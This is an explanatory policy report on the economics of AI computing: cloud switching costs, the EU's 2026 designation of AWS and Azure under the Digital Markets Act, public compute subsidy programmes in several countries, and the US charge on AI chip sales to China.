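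The company would have to make new embeddings from the original texts. For 10 million documents, each represented by 1,536 four-byte numbers, the old embeddings take up about 61 GB. Exporting them at $0.09 per GB would cost less than $6, which the ban on egress fees saves the company. Replacing them would cost $500, assuming 500 tokens per document and a price of $0.10 per million tokens for the new model.

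Fine-tuned weights are the hardest item to move. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and fine-tuning changes them slightly:

new weights = W + BA

W is a block of the original model's weights, and B and A are two much smaller blocks that hold the changes to W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a common method of fine-tuning, B and A together might contain 131,072, less than 1% as many.

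A customer could argue that B and A are exportable because it helped generate them by supplying the examples. The provider could reply that B and A reveal trade secrets about its model. If W belongs to a closed model, exporting B and A would achieve little, because they do nothing without W. The customer would do better to take its examples and fine-tune another model.

The customer is in a much better position if the original model is open, meaning that anyone can download its weights. The customer then has a right to use W that doesn't depend on the old provider, and can combine it with B and A on another cloud. The first section's invented company is also in a good position with the small model it trains itself, because the model's weights are files on rented machines. Moving them to another cloud with Nvidia GPUs should be straightforward, but running them on chips designed by Google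 or Amazon may require software changes.

### What keeps customers from leaving once egress is free?

Proprietary features can make even closely matching services hard to exchange. Amazon and Microsoft each have a service that notifies one program of events in another. Microsoft recommends an open format for these messages, while Amazon documents its own. GeekRadar notes that an open format reduces the translation work, but the application still depends on what each provider puts in the message and on who has permission to read the file. A large company may have hundreds of these connections between programs.

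Committed-spend discounts can cancel the benefit of moving part of the work. Suppose a customer buys $1 million of services a year at list prices, just enough to get 10% off its whole bill, so it pays $900,000. If it moves a tenth of its work to a rival, it loses the discount and pays the full list price for the rest, which is also $900,000. The rival would have to do its share for free to match the first provider's offer. Many discounts are less abrupt. The CMA's 2025 investigation did not find that committed-spend agreements harmed competition, and a rival large enough to take over the whole account can offer its own discount.

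Microsoft's software licences also raise the cost of some moves. Many businesses run their systems on Windows Server, and those with suitable licences and a maintenance plan can reuse those licences on Azure at a reduced rate. But they generally can't bring licences bought after 1 October 2019 to AWS or Google Cloud, where they have to rent the software again.

In a hypothetical case, a server costs $500 a month on every cloud. The Windows software adds $100 on Azure and $400 on AWS, so the totals are $600 and $900. AWS would have to cut its server price by 60%, to $200, to match Azure. Google, which competes with Microsoft, complained to the European Commission in 2024 that customers could pay up to five times as much to run Windows Server on a rival's cloud. It withdrew the complaint in November 2025, after the Commission opened its own investigations into cloud services.

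The component pricing rule lets an owner charge a rival for lost profit, but the charge can't exceed the retail price unless supplying a rival costs more than supplying a customer directly. The rule would therefore not justify a $400 charge if Microsoft sold the same software to its own customers for $100. Microsoft could answer that an Azure customer has already paid for the licence and its maintenance, so $100 understates the retail price. A fair comparison would use the total paid over the life of the licence.

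The ban on switching charges doesn't affect this price difference, which comes from software prices rather than a fee for leaving. A business that depends on Windows would gain more from a rule on software licences than from free egress, but a company that runs AI models on Linux would gain nothing from such a rule.

### How often do customers switch?

The CMA's 2025 investigation found that fewer than 1% of customers switch cloud provider each year. At a steady 1%, fewer than one customer in ten would switch within a decade.

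A low switching rate could mean that customers are locked in or that they are satisfied, as AWS has argued. The figure may also understate competition, because a company can leave its old systems where they are and start new projects with a rival. The old provider would then lose business it had expected to win, but a count of customers would not show this.

Customers' accounts of past and planned moves, given to the CMA and its researchers, are stronger evidence of technical barriers. The supermarket expected its most complex systems to take over a year to move, and it would have to do that engineering work even if it were unhappy with its provider.

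Price rises would provide a better test of technical lock-in. When AWS raised its reserved rate for H200 machines in 2026, some customers had training jobs that would run on any Nvidia cluster, while others had built theirs around AWS's own tools. If the first group left much more often, the difference would measure technical lock-in. A regulator could ask providers for the figures, but it would have to allow for the GPU shortage, which limited all customers' options for switching.

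### Can AI coding agents do the work?

The CMA expects AI coding agents to make switching easier, which is plausible because much of the work suits them. An agent can read the commands for one cloud, write the equivalents for another, and revise the code until the tests pass.

The total saving depends on how much of the project is writing code. Suppose a move takes 1,000 hours, 400 of them spent rewriting software, and an agent makes that part five times faster. The 400 hours fall to 80 and the total to 680, a saving of 32%. Even an agent that did the rewriting instantly would save only 40%. The rest of the time goes on copying data, checking security, training staff and running both systems in parallel. Agents can help with some of those tasks too, but a bank's managers may still want to run both systems for months before they trust the new one enough to turn off the old one.

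Agents might also weaken the licensing barrier. AWS Transform, which Amazon launched in 2025, converts some Windows applications to run on Linux, so the customer no longer needs a Windows Server licence for them. Amazon has an interest in that conversion but less interest in making it easy to leave AWS, a conflict that independent developers of agents don't have.

If the agents work well, the Data Act's lighter duty for software services would matter less, because customers could rewrite their applications cheaply with only an open interface and a complete export. But agents can't export data that a provider withholds or release a customer from a spending commitment.

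### AWS and Azure become gatekeepers

On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers for AWS and Azure under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which places extra duties on companies that control important gateways between businesses and their customers. AWS and Azure are the first cloud services to come under the law. *European Commission designates Microsoft and Amazon cloud services as gatekeepers under DMA* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the Commission investigated together with the ACM.

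The DMA normally relies on size thresholds. According to Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, a company meets them if it has at least €7.5 billion in annual turnover or a market value of €75 billion, and its service has 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. It must also have held this position for three years. AWS and Azure did not meet the user thresholds, partly because cloud companies sell to businesses and can't easily count the individuals who ultimately use their services. The Commission instead used a second route, which lets it consider lock-in, switching costs and market position.

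The Commission found that Amazon and Microsoft are the largest cloud providers in the EU and have led the market for nearly two decades, according to its press release *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*. It also found that proprietary technical features in particular make it hard to switch, and that large investments in AI services reinforce the two companies' position. In *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*, Faisal (2026) puts worldwide market shares at 28% for AWS, 21% for Azure and 14% for Google Cloud.

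Critics doubt that cloud services are gateways. Before the decision, Amazon argued that cloud services don't stand between businesses and their customers as an app store does. ICLE's *Clouded Judgment*, a brief from an American law and economics centre, contends that the Commission confused gatekeeping with size. CSIS's *Brussels vs. Brussels* adds that the Commission has almost always followed the numerical thresholds in the past, so companies had a clear idea whether the law would apply to them.

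These critics have a point. The photo shop's customers reach it through a browser and may never know which cloud it uses. If the shop switched clouds, they could still find it at the same address, whereas an app that left Apple's store would lose its route to many iPhone users. The Commission has stronger evidence that the shop depends on its cloud provider than that the provider controls the shop's customers. A study for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, tries to link the two by counting people who depend on a cloud indirectly, through the services that run on it. The courts may have to decide whether this indirect dependence is enough.

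Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply, until early June 2027. By then, each must also report its changes and publish a summary, according to GeekRadar. The maximum fine for a breach is 10% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Kirkwood, while the Data Act sets no EU-wide maximum fine for breaches of its cloud switching rules.

Several of the DMA's duties go further than the Data Act:

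- A gatekeeper can't impose disproportionate terms on customers who want to end a contract. A Commission official cited by Faisal gave financial penalties as an example. This could limit the early termination penalties that the Data Act leaves alone.
- End users and business users can ask for continuous, real-time access to their data, and not only for an export when they leave.
- A gatekeeper can't use non-public data from businesses on its cloud to compete with them. AWS could not, for example, study the usage data of an AI company that it hosts in order to design a rival product.
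- A gatekeeper can't restrict users from switching between software that they reach through its service. Kirkwood suggests that this could help to separate a cloud provider's software from the rest of its offer.

The DMA's duty to provide continuous access may conflict with the Data Act's rules on fees. The DMA requires gatekeepers to provide the data free of charge, while the Data Act lets every provider pass on its egress costs when a customer uses two clouds in parallel. If egress costs AWS $0.02 per GB, a customer that copies 10,000 GB a month to a rival might pay $200 a month under the Data Act, but could claim under the DMA that it should pay nothing. AWS could reply that the DMA covers access to the data, not unlimited use of its network. The Commission will have to explain how the two laws apply together.

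The DMA is a less certain remedy for Microsoft's software prices. It requires fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to app stores, search engines and social networks, but not to cloud services. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung study instead considers applying a ban on tying to the systems that manage logins and access rights. That might make it easier to use one login system across several clouds, but it wouldn't set the price of a Windows licence.

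Amazon says the decision is wrong on the facts and the law and intends to appeal, according to Faisal. It argues that the designation will deter investment in infrastructure, raise costs and slow European customers' access to AI. An appeal doesn't suspend the duties unless the court orders it. Amazon's warning about investment would be more plausible if the duties capped GPU prices. Most of them leave the company free to set its main prices, though redesigning its services for portability could be expensive.

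Microsoft objected that the Commission had ignored the growth of Google Cloud and Google's Gemini models. *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU's Big Tech gatekeeper rules* (Foo, 2026) reports the same criticism. Google is the smallest of the three providers, but customers can become just as dependent on its proprietary features. Under the DMA, they will have fewer rights against Google than against Amazon or Microsoft. The Data Act's switching rules apply to all three.

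The Commission is still investigating whether the DMA's duties suit cloud computing. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, wants customers to be able to combine services from different providers. *AWS and Microsoft ordered to bring cloud services in line with DMA* (Woollacott, 2026) also quotes her as wanting cloud services to "compete on merit". She has said that cloud companies may face interoperability requirements in future. If these requirements made one provider's storage work with another provider's programs, they could help the owner of the photo shop more than free egress does.

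## What do public computing programmes charge?

Users who can't afford market prices can sometimes get computing time from a government. Programmes in Europe, the United States and the UK give away most of their computing time, India pays part of private suppliers' hourly rate, and Canada refunds part of what companies spend. All of them restrict who can apply, since a price below the market rate usually attracts more requests than a programme can meet.

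The EU and European countries buy supercomputers together through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC). Its AI Factories combine some of these machines with support for AI developers. In the US, the National Science Foundation (NSF) leads the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which pools public machines with contributions from private companies. The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists mainly of public supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge. The IndiaAI Mission and Canada's AI Compute Access Fund instead subsidise the use of commercial clouds.

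| Programme | Who can apply | Price to the user | How it allocates time | Size | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC and AI Factories | Researchers, public bodies and companies in participating countries | Free for public research and small firms' innovation; market price for commercial use | Queue for small requests, peer review for large ones | 30,324 GPUs in October 2025, with the EU controlling up to half the time | Awards of one month to a year; partnership ends in 2033 |
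| NAIRR (US) | US researchers and educators, some small firms | Free | Review of short proposals | Public machines plus resources from over 25 private partners | Awards of up to 3 or 12 months |
| IndiaAI | Start-ups, researchers, students | 60% of the supplier's rate; free for selected foundation models | Application with a draft bill | Over 38,000 GPUs | Fixed budget of just over ₹100 billion for the whole mission |
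| AIRR (UK) | Researchers, companies, public bodies | Free, within subsidy limits for companies | Small awards on application; peer review and partial lottery for large ones | 5,448 Nvidia superchips and 1,024 Intel GPUs, plus a newer machine | Awards of 3 to 12 months |
| AI Compute Access Fund (Canada) | Canadian companies with fewer than 500 staff | One third of eligible costs in Canada, half abroad | Competitive call, now closed | C$300 million | Foreign computing until 31 March 2027, Canadian until 31 March 2028 |

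### Free time awarded on merit

EuroHPC's founding regulation makes the EU's share of computing time free for public-sector users, for company research under certain EU programmes, and for SMEs working on their own innovations. Users other than these SMEs must follow open-science rules for sharing what they learn.

The EU gets computing time on each machine in proportion to what it paid, up to 50% on the largest machines and 35% on mid-range ones. The host countries allocate the rest, so EuroHPC's own calls offer at most half of the time on the network's GPUs. *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* (Wood, 2025) counted 30,324 of these GPUs, with another 27,104 on the way. Up to 30% of the EU's share can go to companies' AI projects, according to slides from Adra (2025), a European association for AI, data and robotics. If the EU controlled half of the time on a machine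 with 1,000 GPUs, these projects could use the equivalent of up to 150 GPUs.

EuroHPC handles small requests quickly and examines large ones more closely. A beginner can get 5,000 GPU-hours within two working days, according to a presentation by Wood. Under EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*, experienced SMEs can get up to 50,000 GPU-hours for at most three months, with approval in four working days. Companies that need more go through peer review and have up to a year to use their hours.

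The UK has a similar system of tiered awards. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes a "Gateway" award of up to 10,000 GPU-hours, open to first-time users. Small companies developing AI products can get 20,000. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours per project from a pool of about 8 million, enough for 160 projects at the minimum or five at the maximum.

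Applicants to the open access call each had to review up to five other applicants' proposals. The organisers used separate pools so that nobody could improve their own ranking by marking down a competitor. They sorted the proposals into three tiers and could choose partly at random within the top two. A lottery makes sense if reviewers can tell strong proposals from weak ones but can't reliably rank those that are nearly equal. The UK can also pause a user's access for urgent national work, so free users risk delays.

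NAIRR offers more varied resources. UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026), a guide from a Californian university, lists H100 GPUs, specialised AI chips and credits for OpenAI and Anthropic models, all free to researchers. The companies that contribute these resources may gain future customers, because once the credits run out, a laboratory that has built its software around one company's model will have to pay the ordinary price or adapt the software to another model.

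### A subsidised rate from private suppliers

Companies in the Indian scheme bid to supply GPU time, and the government publishes their rates. A user applies for a subsidy by sending in a draft bill based on those rates. In early 2025 the average bid was ₹115.85 per GPU-hour and the government offered to pay 40%, according to Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*. The user would pay ₹69.51, close to the ₹65 the government advertised in 2026.

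Users may pay much more for a particular machine than the advertised average of ₹65 per GPU-hour. IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* (2026) lists an on-demand machine with eight Nvidia A100s at about ₹3,176 an hour, or ₹397 per GPU. If this is the price before the subsidy, the user would still pay ₹238 per GPU-hour after it. That is more than three and a half times the advertised average and only 8% below the ₹259 that India's IT minister gave as the global market rate in early 2025. The average probably includes cheaper chips and longer bookings, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a short project on a large machine.

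According to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups Building Foundational AI*, the government pays the whole computing bill for companies training India's own foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt). The 40% rate applies to running models and building applications.

### A grant or voucher spent in the market

Canada's federal fund lets companies choose their own supplier. It covers up to two thirds of eligible costs at Canadian data centres and up to half elsewhere, according to the federal industry department's *Program Guide* (ISED, 2025). Projects must have eligible costs of C$100,000 to C$5 million. A foreign cloud company counts as Canadian if it has a registered Canadian entity and keeps the data and machines in Canada, so the higher rate can also subsidise purchases from an American provider.

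The company receives the refund only after paying its supplier. The refund may also be a loan. ISED asks for repayment from companies whose projects don't show strong benefits to Canada, and can waive repayment for others if they meet agreed milestones.

The fund doesn't cover data transfer fees. A Canadian company that moves its data to another cloud to get cheaper GPUs gets help with the GPU bill but pays the whole egress fee itself, so the subsidy doesn't reduce that barrier to switching.

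In a summer 2026 voucher trial, the UK government's *Cloud access call* (2026) offered about 20 SMEs up to £400,000 each in credits for approved cloud providers. If too many applied, the organisers would filter the applications and hold a ballot.

Grants and vouchers spare the government from buying chips that may soon be out of date, but they add to demand without adding any GPUs. In a shortage, subsidised companies may outbid unsubsidised ones for the same machines, and some of the public money then ends up as higher revenue for cloud companies.

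The EU's planned AI gigafactories, very large computing centres for advanced models, combine public and private provision. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) lets the EU pay up to 17% of the cost of a centre's computing equipment, or promise to buy computing time of the same value. Participating countries must at least match this, and a private consortium pays the rest. If the equipment cost €1 billion and the EU and one country each paid €170 million, the public would get 34% of the computing time. The EU must offer its share free to public bodies, and to SMEs and fast-growing scale-ups for their own innovation work. Since the consortium pays all the running costs, it would have to recover the cost of serving these free users from its paying customers.

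### One project under each design

Suppose a small company needs 10,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $30,000 at the market price of $3 per GPU-hour. A public supercomputer costs the government $2.50 per GPU-hour, including power and staff. After the company's application succeeds, the market price rises by 40% to $4.20, about the same percentage increase as in H100 rental prices in spring 2026.

| Design | User pays at $3 | State pays at $3 | User pays at $4.20 | State pays at $4.20 |
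|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free time on a public machine | $0 | $25,000 | $0 | $25,000 |
| 40% subsidy, supplier's rate fixed | $18,000 | $12,000 | $18,000 | $12,000 |
| 40% subsidy, supplier's rate follows the market | $18,000 | $12,000 | $25,200 | $16,800 |
| Two-thirds grant, capped at the original award | $10,000 | $20,000 | $22,000 | $20,000 |
| Voucher for $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 | $12,000 | $30,000 |

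When a company gets free computing time, the state rather than the company bears the risk of a fall in the market price, because the state has already bought the machine. If the price fell to $2, the state would be spending $25,000 on computing that it could have bought for $20,000. The state also loses if the machine becomes obsolete early.

Under a fixed subsidised rate, the supplier bears the risk that market prices will rise. It could earn $42,000 elsewhere for hours that earn $30,000 under the scheme, so it has a reason to leave or offer only its older chips. India's price list is dated 13 March 2026, which suggests that rates can change. If suppliers can raise them, users and the government share the extra cost.

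The grant is the riskiest for the company. Canada confirms the funding amount when it makes an offer, so a company whose supplier raises prices afterwards may have to cover the whole increase. In the example, its own bill more than doubles. A company that couldn't find the extra $12,000 would get only 7,143 GPU-hours for the original $30,000. A company can reduce this risk by agreeing on a fixed price with its supplier before accepting the grant.

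The programmes also have size limits. The project fits the UK's Gateway award exactly. In Europe, it is too large for the 5,000-hour beginners' route but well within the Fast Lane limit. At $30,000, it is far below the C$100,000 minimum for Canada's fund, so the company would have to include other computing costs in its application.

### Demand, unused GPUs and waiting times

British start-ups have asked for far more free computing time than the government can supply. In the first three months of one scheme, over 200 applicants requested more than 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). The UK's largest public machine, Isambard-AI, has 5,448 superchips, each with one GPU, so it could supply only about 48 million GPU-hours a year even if it ran non-stop and served nobody else. The 67 million figure probably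 overstates what the applicants needed, since they could ask for extra hours at no charge. The government doubled the time available to these start-ups in June 2026.

India, by contrast, has had unused capacity. *Democratising Compute in India* (2026), from the Indian policy research centre Takshashila Institution, found in February that the portal had just over 300 users after nearly a year. They were using 15,114 of roughly 40,000 GPUs, or 38%, while the government planned to add 25,000 more. The paper suggests that bureaucratic hurdles may be delaying access. By late March the government had approved 190 projects, according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

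Private suppliers own the GPUs and may be able to rent them to other customers, so those left unused by the Indian programme were not necessarily idle. The government pays a subsidy only for approved use, whereas taxpayers would have paid for all of a public supercomputer even if 62% of it stood idle.

Canada's AI minister called the fund oversubscribed, but the money has been slow to arrive. Applications closed on 31 July 2025, and ISED aimed to decide within 60 to 90 business days, or by about mid-December. The first large set of awards came in May 2026, when 44 projects received C$66 million, according to RefDesk's *Ottawa Awards $66M to 44 AI Companies*. The awards averaged C$1.5 million and used 22% of the fund. ISED was still assessing other proposals, so the low share doesn't mean that demand was weak. But a subsidy that came nine months after applications closed may have been useless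 to a company that couldn't delay its training run.

EuroHPC awarded about 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects after opening in December 2021, an average of 62,000 each. A node is one computer in the cluster and may contain several GPUs. Wood gave these totals in October 2025, and *EuroHPC AI Factories* (Axner, 2026) gave the same ones in January 2026, so they were probably out of date by then. The totals cover time awarded rather than time used, and they exclude applicants who got nothing.

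NAIRR has supported over 800 research projects since 2024, according to NSF, but this figure also doesn't show how many applicants it turned away. Granted AI, a grant listing site, gives a review time of two weeks for small awards. For 12-month projects, a request that arrives by the 15th gets a decision by the end of the following month, so researchers could wait between six and eleven weeks, depending on when they apply. European and American waiting times are mostly official targets, so actual waits may be longer.

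### Is free computing time wasted or captured?

People who pay nothing for GPU time have little reason to economise. A researcher might leave a badly written program running overnight, or ask for 100,000 GPU-hours when 60,000 would be enough. Even a small fee gives researchers a reason to use less. Norway's national provider, Sigma2, charges non-commercial researchers 5.6 kroner (roughly half a US dollar) per GPU-hour towards its operating costs, according to its *User contribution model (Pricing)*. At that rate, a project using 10,000 GPU-hours would cost 56,000 kroner, and cutting its use by a tenth would save 5,600.

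Programmes that charge no fee rely on administrative checks. The UK sets usage quotas, and EuroHPC asks users for a final report. These checks are better at detecting unused time than badly used time, because a GPU is equally busy whether or not the experiment is useful.

Free computing time may also go to the people who are best at applying for it. The UK's open access call scores applicants partly on their previous use of GPUs, which favours established groups. Companies the government has invested in can do better still. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* describes awards to these companies of up to 1 million GPU-hours. At $3 an hour, an award of that size would be worth $3 million. The government gains when these companies succeed, so it has a financial reason to favour them over other applicants.

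India selected 12 of more than 500 proposals for its foundation model programme, according to the government's press office (PIB, 2026). The government describes all 12 teams as start-ups, but one is Tech Mahindra's Maker's Lab, part of a large IT company that could probably afford to buy GPU time itself. This doesn't prove favouritism, since a country that wants a competitive model of its own may get further by giving 12 teams enough computing power than by spreading it too thinly across 500.

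The main argument against fees is that they exclude the people a programme is meant to help. A company with investors can pay $18,000 for the project in the example, but a doctoral student can't. This can happen even with a large subsidy. In Canada, applicants must have revenue or have raised a substantial first round of investment, known as Series A, and must pay their suppliers before claiming a refund, so the youngest companies are the least likely to qualify. Applicants must also have a computing contract in place or in progress, so some of the money probably pays for GPU time they would have bought anyway.

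Comparing the UK with India reveals little about the effect of a fee, because the Indian scheme also has stricter paperwork, different users and a much larger pool. Time is free in the UK and demand is excessive, while users pay in India and most of the GPUs had no subsidised user. The stronger case is for a small charge like Norway's, combined with free awards for students and beginners. It would discourage careless use while costing established groups far less than the market price. If a public research grant paid the fee, researchers would still have a reason to economise as long as their group could keep any money it saved.

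### Why companies often pay more

Free computing time gives a company an advantage over rivals that have to buy it. EU state-aid rules and the UK's Subsidy Control Act 2022 limit such advantages. They generally allow more support for early research than for work on a product nearly ready to sell, and more for small companies than for large ones. A company that pays the full market price receives no subsidy, so these limits do not apply.

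The UK's open access call caps the award as a share of a company's total project costs:

| Type of project | Micro or small company | Medium-sized company |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study or industrial research | 70% | 60% |
| Experimental development | 45% | 35% |

The smallest award, 50,000 GPU-hours, would be worth $150,000 at $3 an hour. To receive all of it, a small company doing industrial research would need a project costing at least $214,000, including $64,000 of its own spending on staff and other items. For experimental development, the project would have to cost at least $333,000, including $183,000 from the company. A company with many engineers may already spend that much, but a two-person start-up may not qualify for the full award. Universities don't face these limits.

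EuroHPC's regulation requires commercial users to pay market prices and limits them to 20% of the EU's share of time on each machine. Where that share is half, they can use at most 10% of the machine's total time. Their fees help cover EuroHPC's operating costs.

The same 20% limit applies to Slovenia's national share of the supercomputer HPC Vega. The commercial price is €4.51 an hour before tax for a GPU node, plus a flat fee of about €902 a year for each project. Each node has four A100s, so the rate is about €1.13 per GPU-hour, and a project that used 10,000 GPU-hours in a year would cost roughly €12,200, including the flat fee. The price is low partly because the chips are old. A company that needs newer ones may have to use a private cloud even if it qualifies as a commercial user.

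EuroHPC is also planning a machine mainly for companies, called INNOVATE, which Scientific Computing World describes in *EuroHPC launches tender for Europe's first industrial supercomputer*. Under the regulation, the EU can contribute up to 35% of the purchase cost of such machines, and private partners are expected to pay the rest.

### Plans for ending the subsidies

Canada's subsidy has the clearest end dates, but it does not fall gradually. A company that spends C$1.5 million a year at Canadian data centres could pay C$500,000 of that until 31 March 2028 and the full amount from the next day. If it spent the same amount on computing abroad, its share would rise from C$750,000 to C$1.5 million on 1 April 2027, unless it moved the work to Canada. A subsidy that fell in steps would give companies more time to raise their prices or use less computing.

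In the US, by contrast, the NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is now making it permanent (Government Executive, 2026). In September NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run it (Bruch, 2026). The award pays for coordination and user support, so the supply of free GPU time will still depend on public machines and on companies' willingness to contribute.

EuroHPC describes access as "currently" free, which leaves room for a fee later. The partnership is due to end on 31 December 2033, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2021/1173* (2021). Contracts for gigafactories must set out "phasing-out conditions" where appropriate, but these concern the gigafactory and the public's rights in it, not a schedule for charging users.

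A company's growth may end its subsidy sooner than any of these dates. A European company that becomes too large to count as an SME generally loses its right to free computing time for its own innovation work. If it had been using 50,000 GPU-hours a year, it could then face an annual bill of $150,000 at $3 an hour. The gigafactory rules soften this by including scale-ups, although those companies are the most likely to be able to pay.

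## How would charges work where compute is restricted for safety or security?

Governments already restrict who can buy the most powerful AI chips, and some researchers also want limits on very large training runs. Since 2025 the US government has demanded a share of the revenue from certain AI chip sales to China. Most other charging schemes, such as compute taxes and tradable permits, are still proposals.

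*Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that compute is easier to control than data or algorithms. Large data centres are hard to hide, the owner of a chip can refuse access to it, officials can count chips and operations, and very few companies make the most advanced chips. These features also make compute fairly easy to tax, because a government can find the users, measure what they use and cut off those who don't pay.

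### The US charge on chip sales to China

In April 2025 the Trump administration barred Nvidia from shipping its H20 chip to China. It relented after Nvidia and a rival chipmaker, AMD, agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. In August 2025 Nvidia told investors that no published regulation yet required the payment. The Tax Policy Center, an American research group, said the deal was in effect an export tax.

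In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the more powerful H200, this time for 25% of sales. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, described the negotiation to members of Congress on 1 December 2026. Huang said that Trump first asked for 50%, that Huang suggested 15%, and that Huang accepted when Trump decided on 25%. On a $30,000 chip, these rates come to $15,000, $4,500 and $7,500. The charge is therefore a market fee, unrelated to what it costs the government to review a sale.

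The government used two measures to put the 25% into effect. The first was a rule of 13 January 2026 from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for these chips. It now considers each application on its merits, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The seller must show that the export won't reduce the supply available to US customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory has tested the chips in the United States.

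A day later Trump imposed a 25% import duty on the same class of chips. His proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, consumer products and public bodies. It also bars importers from reclaiming the duty on chips they re-export, as they often can with other goods.

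TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, so a chip bound for China has to be shipped to the United States for testing, and the duty is due when it arrives. The Washington think tank CNAS concluded in *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) that the two measures together amount to a 25% export fee.

### Is the charge legal?

The indirect route matters because American law restricts charging for exports directly. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids any fee "in connection with" an application for an export licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) finds it uncertain whether an import duty avoids both bans.

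The president's authority for the duty comes from a 1962 trade law that lets him "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. Defenders of the charge can cite a 1976 Supreme Court decision that this power includes licence fees. They can also argue that Nvidia could avoid the duty by making the chips in America, which would serve the law's purpose. But the proclamation's stated reason for the duty is dependence on foreign chips, and exempting nearly every chip that stays in the country undermines that reason.

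Dong (2026) argues in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that courts should look at how the charge works in practice, as the Supreme Court has done with other taxes. Dong works for a group that brings legal cases over AI safety, but her argument seems the stronger one on this point. Without the testing rule, Nvidia would have no reason to bring China-bound chips to America, and the duty would raise almost nothing.

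Courts can uphold a charge on exports if it is a user fee, meaning a payment for a service the government provides to the exporter. They check whether the amount roughly matches the exporter's use of that service. A 25% duty fails this test because it rises with the chip's price, not with the length of the review. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration doesn't appear to have claimed that the duty is a user fee.

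It is harder to say who would sue. Nvidia has little reason to, because the government could respond to a defeat by refusing the licences. Dong lists other possible plaintiffs, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies that lose Chinese customers, and states whose tax revenue falls with Nvidia's profits. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in Delaware in January 2026, but they asked for company records rather than an end to the charge.

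Members of Congress objected to the original 15% on the same legal grounds in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez (2025), and complained that officials were openly considering similar deals with other companies. In November 2026 the senior Democrats on the two congressional tax committees opened an investigation, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. Shilov (2026), in *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*, reports that Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, also considers the arrangement illegal.

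### How much has the charge restricted?

Other limits have held back sales more than the charge has. Companies applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Republicans' *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were H200s. Some applicants may have asked for more than they expected to sell, but they requested almost four times as many chips as BIS approved, which suggests that many buyers would have paid the 25% charge.

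Beijing then restricted imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large shipments. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them. It gave no reason and did not say whether it would resume.

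If customs valued those chips at their sale price, the duty on them came to about $600 million. An early estimate cited in *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* put the total revenue at $6.5 billion, or 0.13% of US tax revenue. Shipments have stopped, so the charge brings in nothing from Nvidia's H200s. When governments fix the number of chips that can cross the border, a fee mainly determines how the buyer, the seller and the treasury divide the money.

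### Licence fees and identity checks

A regulator that supervises AI developers needs inspectors and computing time for tests, and it could ask the developers to pay. An early version of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have let a new state office charge developers fees up to the reasonable cost of administering the law. Later amendments removed the office, and the governor vetoed the bill.

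Suppose supervising six developers costs $60 million a year. If they split the cost equally, each pays $10 million. If the regulator divides it in proportion to compute use, a company that uses half of the total pays $30 million. Either way, the fee is small compared with the cost of a $1 billion training run, so it would fund oversight without discouraging many runs.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission already charges the largest online platforms for the cost of supervising them, up to 0.05% of each company's worldwide net income. A similar ceiling would work badly for AI, because a developer that spends heavily and makes a loss would owe nothing. In the United States, a cost-based fee for chip export licences would probably need a new law, since the 2018 ban on such fees makes no exception for recovering costs.

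Supervision also depends on knowing who is using the chips. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies check their customers' identities, as banks do. The checks would apply above a compute threshold that the government could adjust over time. The companies would also keep records and report high-risk customers.

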